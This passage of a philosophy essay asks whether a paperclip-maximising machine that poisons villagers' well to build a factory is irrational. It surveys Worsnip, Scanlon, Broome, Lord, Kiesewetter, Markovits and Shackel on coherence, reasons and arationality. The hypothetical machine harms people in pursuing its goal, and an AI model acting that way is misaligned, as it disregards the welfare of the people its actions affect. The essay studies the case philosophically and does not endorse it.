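The first step is plausible only if "irrational" means failing to respond to reasons. But Foot supports the second by pointing out that an immoral man need not defeat his own purposes, which shows that he is coherent but not that he responds to reasons. Worsnip raises the same objection to Bernard Williams's claim that it is "bluff" to call a cruel man irrational.

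Someone can seem rational even when he plainly has a reason to act differently, so even if we feel that the factory-builder isn't irrational, that doesn't show that it has no reason to spare the well. Worsnip gives the example of Ben, who wants above all to do nothing wrong. Ben knows that eating meat causes animals to suffer, but he eats it because he believes, without good grounds, that their suffering hardly matters. Suppose that he is mistaken and eating meat is wrong. Even a Humean should then say that he has a reason to stop, since he is frustrating his own strongest desire. Yet in a sense he seems perfectly rational, because he is following his own principles.

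None of this proves that the builder has a reason to spare the well. Worsnip thinks we should assume that moral requirements give people reasons until someone shows otherwise, and that anyone who accepts the requirements but denies the reasons must explain how there can be one without the other. Foot's supporters can reply that etiquette shows how a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it.

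The two verdicts may also seem to pull the builder in opposite directions, if coherence requires it to build the factory while its reasons require it not to. Whether they do depends on how we state the requirement of coherence. Let $G$ mean that the builder has its goal and its beliefs about the two projects, $F$ that it intends to build the factory, and $R(\dots)$ that rationality requires whatever is in the brackets. There are two possibilities, which philosophers call narrow-scope and wide-scope:

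$$\text{narrow: } G \to R(F) \qquad\qquad \text{wide: } R(G \to F)$$

On the narrow version, a builder with the goal and the beliefs is required to build the factory. The wide version forbids only having that goal and those beliefs without intending to build. The builder could satisfy it by building the factory or by ceasing to care only about clips, and the second would also let it respond to the villagers' need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. If she doesn't intend to use one, she is incoherent. But she could become coherent by deciding not to kill him, so we needn't conclude that she has any reason to pick up the cleaver.

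### Verdicts on the factory-builder

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon reserves "irrational" for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements, such as someone who recognises a reason and isn't moved by it. Someone who fails to see a reason at all may be unreasonable or insensitive, but Scanlon would not call him irrational. The builder has never judged that the villagers' thirst counts against the factory, so it isn't irrational in this sense. Scanlon also rejects the Kantian argument for a harsher verdict. In the 3:16 AM interview *what we owe each other*, he denies that every rational agent must recognise Kant's categorical imperative.

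Broome reaches a similar verdict. McHugh and Way explain in *Broome on Reasoning* that, for him, rationality means satisfying certain requirements, such as intending the means to one's ends and intending to do what one believes one ought to do. The builder intends the means to its end and has no belief that it ought to do anything else, so it meets these requirements. Broome can still say that it ought to spare the well.

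One argument for separating rationality from reasons in this way is that whether someone is rational seems to depend only on her mind. Suppose two factory-builders have the same beliefs, goals and evidence. One factory will poison a well. The other's waste will drain harmlessly into an old mine, though its builder has no way of knowing this. Only the first builder's waste gives anyone a reason to object, but it would be odd to call one builder more rational than the other. Defenders of substantive rationality can agree, because they consider only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available, and these are the same for both builders.

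According to Worsnip, neither Errol Lord nor Benjamin Kiesewetter would condemn the builder as irrational, although both explain rationality in terms of reasons. Lord holds that rationality requires only that we respond to reasons we possess. To possess a reason, an agent must be in a position to know the relevant fact and must know how to use it as a reason, which involves being at least somewhat disposed to act on it. The builder knows about the thirst but has no disposition to spare the well because of it, so it doesn't possess the reason and isn't irrational to ignore it. (It would guard the well if it needed the villagers' labour, but then it would be responding to the loss of clips.) Lord accepts this result for people who care nothing for morality, and says we can still speak harshly to them or lock them up.

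Worsnip objects that the same condition would excuse a man who believes the earth is flat. He knows what scientists say but thinks they are part of a conspiracy, so he isn't disposed to believe them. On Lord's account, he would not possess their testimony as a reason and would not be irrational to reject it. Most of us think he is irrational, even if his theory is coherent. Someone with no disposition to follow good evidence also seems less rational than someone who has the disposition and occasionally fails to use it.

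Kiesewetter's account is different. He thinks rationality requires us to respond correctly to the reasons our evidence gives us, so if the thirst is a strong enough reason, the builder violates a requirement of rationality. But he calls an agent irrational only if its attitudes *guarantee* such a violation, whatever its situation. Believing both that it is raining and that it isn't would guarantee one. Intending to build the factory doesn't, because the builder's reasons could support it in some situations, for instance if the clips were needed to stop a much worse disaster.

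Kiesewetter does count Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays as irrational, on the grounds that no possible situation could justify that attitude. It is also hard to see what situation could justify caring only about paperclips. If none could, Kiesewetter may have to say that the builder's goal is irrational but its intention to build the factory is not.

This would be an awkward result, and Worsnip describes another. Suppose it is a necessary truth that we should always do what produces the most happiness, whoever enjoys it. On Kiesewetter's test, someone who intends to start a nuclear war would not count as irrational, because in some possible situation a nuclear war would do more good than harm. But someone who intends to favour her sister's happiness over a stranger's slightly greater happiness would be irrational, because no possible situation could justify this. The test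 depends on the range of possible situations in which an intention would be mistaken, which can have little to do with how serious the mistake is.

### An attempt to find incoherence in the builder

Some Kantians would deny that the builder is even coherent. Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), argues that anyone who values anything is structurally irrational unless she also values humanity. She thinks it is incoherent, for example, to value flossing without valuing the healthy teeth it leads to, or to value healthy teeth without valuing freedom from pain or a longer life. She argues that valuing these commits a person to valuing herself, and therefore to valuing humanity in everyone.

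Worsnip replies that a coherent person might floss for some other purpose, or value flossing for its own sake. The flosser seems incoherent only because we can't think of any other good reason to floss, and that is a judgement about reasons. He holds that we should be able to detect structural irrationality without such judgements. For example, people of any political view can see that it is inconsistent to believe that all taxes are illegitimate but that sales taxes are legitimate. In the builder's case, the chain that Markovits describes has only one step, because the builder values wire for the sake of clips and clips for their own sake. If we think clips are a poor place to stop, we are criticising the builder's goal.

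Maurice's holiday preferences pose some difficulty for Worsnip's rule. Broome argued that we can't tell whether they form a cycle until we decide whether it is rational to care about looking like a coward. If Broome is right, at least one charge of incoherence depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Worsnip could answer, as the moderate Humean does, that we need to know only what Maurice actually cares about. The builder's preferences don't raise this difficulty.

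Wedgwood and Declan Smithies challenge the distinction more generally, because they think that responding to reasons and being coherent are the same thing. If our evidence consists of our own mental states, then responding to it means making those states fit together. The builder's intention might then conflict with its own knowledge of the villagers' thirst. Fogal and Worsnip reply that this uses "coherence" too broadly. Suppose a baseball fan believes that the Orioles will win today because she honestly overestimates how strong her evidence is. Her belief is badly supported, but it doesn't conflict with any of her other attitudes. If the builder has made a mistake about what matters, it is like her, since it has no opinion about what matters that its intention could contradict.

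### Whether the dispute is about a word

We can test whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Kiesewetter and Worsnip mostly agree once we do this. If the villagers' thirst is a decisive reason for the builder to spare the well, both would say that the builder responds badly to its reasons and that its intention to build would be justified in some other situation. Worsnip calls this failure substantive irrationality, while Kiesewetter calls it a failure to do what rationality requires and reserves "irrational" for something worse. The terms vary even among people describing the same theory. Fink calls such a failure substantive irrationality when he explains the view he attributes to Lord and Kiesewetter.

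Much of the difference between Worsnip and Broome disappears in the same way. Broome doesn't deny that agents have reasons or that it is important to respond to them, but he doesn't call responding to reasons rationality.

The choice of label can still do harm if it hides an argument. Shackel (2015), in *The Normativity of Rationality*, complains that "substantive rationality" sounds like an answer to someone who asks why he should be moral. He already wants to avoid muddled thinking, so he may feel some pressure to be moral if we tell him immorality is irrational. But if "irrational" just means that he ignores moral reasons, we have told him nothing new. Similarly, the villagers gain nothing by calling the builder substantively irrational unless they can show that there are reasons it is ignoring.

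Without the word "rational", almost everyone can agree that the factory would produce 100 more expected clips than the workshop, that the builder's preferences are coherent, and that it gives the villagers' thirst no weight of its own. At least three questions remain:

- Is the thirst a reason for the builder to spare the well, even though sparing it would serve none of its goals?
- If the thirst would be a reason for any human being, is it also one for a machine that cannot respond to it?
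- Does coherence matter in itself, or only when it helps an agent do what it has reason to do?

Hume's followers and Parfit disagree about the first, and they would still disagree if they used a different word. Scanlon's account of reasons clarifies the disagreement. According to Metapsychology's review of his 2014 book, *Being Realistic about Reasons*, he treats being a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent, the agent's circumstances, and an action or attitude. In the villagers' case, the fact is their thirst and the action is sparing the well. Parfit could say that the relation holds even if the agent is the builder, while Williams would say that it holds only for agents whose motivations could lead them to care about the thirst.

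### Whether the builder is arational

A thermostat set to 18 degrees will heat an empty house all winter. We may call this a stupid way to spend money, but nobody thinks the thermostat has reasoned badly, because it can't think about money at all. Some people would say the same of the paperclip maximiser, that it doesn't reject the villagers' claims because it can't recognise a claim.

In *Rationality, reasons, and rules*, Hooker distinguishes *having* rationality, which means possessing certain capacities, from *being* rational, which means exercising them correctly. Someone who has rationality can therefore be irrational, but something without it can seemingly be neither rational nor irrational. So we need to know which capacities rationality requires.

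Shackel describes rationality as the capacity to have and pursue goals in the light of information. The factory-builder has this capacity, since it would switch to the workshop if it learned that the factory was likely to fail. A thermostat also responds to information about the temperature, so we need to explain why it doesn't have a goal. Perhaps its response is too simple, because it would keep sending the same signal after someone cut the wire to the boiler. But then the difference between the thermostat and the builder may be one of degree.

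The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent proposal for another requirement, that an agent can have intentions only if it is somewhat disposed to notice and repair conflicts among its own attitudes. Suppose someone says that she intends to go shopping today, knows that she must get on her bike now to do so, and is fully aware that she doesn't intend to get on it. If she has no tendency to change any of these attitudes, she arguably doesn't intend to go shopping. The thermostat fails this test. The maximiser we imagined earlier, which reviewed its plans and corrected the fault that made it choose the workshop, seems to pass. A simpler maximiser that only carries out its calculations may not have intentions that could be rational or irrational.

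A more demanding requirement is the ability to think about what to do in general. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe practical reason as the human capacity to settle what to do through reflection. The builder settles what to do by counting expected clips. Even if it can review the count, it cannot consider whether it should be counting clips.

A machine can have some of these capacities without the others, so we need not give one verdict on the whole machine. We can criticise the builder's beliefs about steel because it can weigh evidence, and its choice of means because it can compare plans. If it can't assess ends, its goal may be arational even though its beliefs and plans are not. On this view, an instrumentalist is right that we can't criticise the builder's goal as irrational, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of all goals, since human beings can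 reflect on theirs.

Worsnip's flat-earther makes this exemption look too generous, because he also fails to respond to good reasons. But he weighs evidence sensibly when he reads a bus timetable, so he has an ability that he fails to use properly. The builder also weighs evidence sensibly. Whether it is more like the flat-earther or the thermostat depends on whether responding to reasons is one ability or several. If Railton is right that learning from evidence and learning what matters ethically have a common basis, the builder may have the relevant ability and misuse it. If they are separate, an engineer could give the builder the first without the second, and it would then be no more irrational about its goal than the thermostat.

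An inability to respond to a reason might excuse the builder without removing the reason. Lois had a reason not to eat the fish, although she wasn't irrational to eat it. We could likewise say that the builder has a reason to spare the well but can't recognise it. This seems more natural than saying that a flood has a reason to flow elsewhere, because the builder can at least choose what to do. But the comparison with Lois is imperfect, because she would stop eating if someone told her about the salmonella, whereas nothing we could tell the builder about the villagers would make it care about them. Williams would conclude that the builder never had the reason.

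### Whether coherence has any authority

An instrumentalist who calls the builder rational usually means it as praise. But if the builder's attitudes are merely coherent, we can ask whether it has any reason to make them so. The same question arises for humans, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to answer.

Some say we have reason to be coherent because we couldn't govern ourselves, or be agents at all, without coherence. Others say that nobody could interpret us without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a slightly incoherent person still seems able to govern her own life, and that it isn't obvious that everyone always has a reason to be self-governing or easy to interpret. Broome believes that whenever rationality requires something of us, the requirement is itself a reason to do it. But McHugh and Way point out that he admits he has no argument for this,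 and they doubt that coherence is worth having for its own sake.

The losses that incoherence can cause might instead give an agent a reason to be coherent. If someone's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer her bets that she will accept and that together guarantee a loss. Shackel reports Broome's objection that she would have the same reason to avoid losing money even if rationality did not require coherent beliefs. The reason seems to come from the value of money. An incoherent maximiser could likewise lose clips in a series of bad trades, but this gives it a reason to be coherent only if it has a reason to care about clips. Shackel himself doubts that we can separate the requirement from the loss so neatly, because on Ramsey's theory we work out an agent's degrees of belief and utilities together, from the bets it would accept.

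The assumption that there is always a reason to be coherent also has an unwelcome consequence in the builder's case. On the wide version of the requirement, an agent can become coherent by taking the means or by giving up the end. But suppose a fault stops the builder from intending to build the factory, and nothing can change its goal or its beliefs. Then it can become coherent only by forming the intention to build. If it has a reason to be coherent, and a reason for an end is also a reason for the only possible means to it, then it has a reason to intend to poison the well. Some philosophers deny that a reason for an end is always a reason for the means. Michael Bratman, who bases the reason for coherence on self-governance, suggests that this reason doesn't apply when the agent can't change its attitudes. Others conclude that there was never a reason to be coherent as such.

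Shackel regards rationality as a servant. On this view, if we care about the right things and our beliefs are true, acting rationally will mean doing what we ought to do. The woman who builds the workshop because she cares about the villagers is in this position. The builder reasons in much the same way, but it cares about the wrong thing, so its rationality gives it no reason to act as it does. Shackel therefore accepts that the builder is rational but denies that its rationality counts in favour of the factory.

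McHugh and Way reach a similar result from an account of good reasoning. They suggest that reasoning is correct if, other things being equal, it takes us from correct attitudes to a correct conclusion, and we are in a position to be sensitive to this. For example, if it is permissible to visit Venice, and buying a ticket is part of visiting, then it is permissible to buy the ticket. The builder reasons from its intention to make as many clips as possible to an intention to build the factory. If the first intention were correct, the second would be too. So we can say that the builder reasons correctly from a bad starting point, without claiming that coherence is valuable in itself.

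### Usage and the word "intelligence"

How people use the word "rational" doesn't settle what to call the builder, because even philosophers use it differently depending on what they are discussing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the view that rationality is just coherence is much more popular among those who write about action than among those who write about belief. Most philosophers who study knowledge and belief call someone irrational for ignoring the evidence, even if her beliefs are consistent. Worsnip thinks this difference is a fact about our intuitions that still needs explaining. A Humean can explain it by the difference between beliefs and desires.

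This kind of evidence helps us predict how listeners will understand the word, and so avoid confusion, but it can't show whether the villagers' thirst is a reason for the builder. The builder's reasons would stay the same even if everyone started calling it irrational.

Some writers, including Bostrom, avoid these problems by talking about intelligence instead. But this word isn't neutral. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. To decide which abilities count as intelligence, we must decide which are worth having.

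Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show this with rival definitions of human-level AI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work. Another proposal would test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test that many systems without bodies would fail however well they could plan. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make such choices openly and give more of those affected a say, though they don't think the choices are mistakes.

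Defining intelligence as instrumental rationality alone is a choice of the same kind. The definition suits Bostrom's purpose, but misjudging the strength of steel would then count against the builder's intelligence, while failing to see why anyone would mind a poisoned well would not. Someone who thought that understanding what matters is part of intelligence would rate the builder differently but predict the same behaviour.
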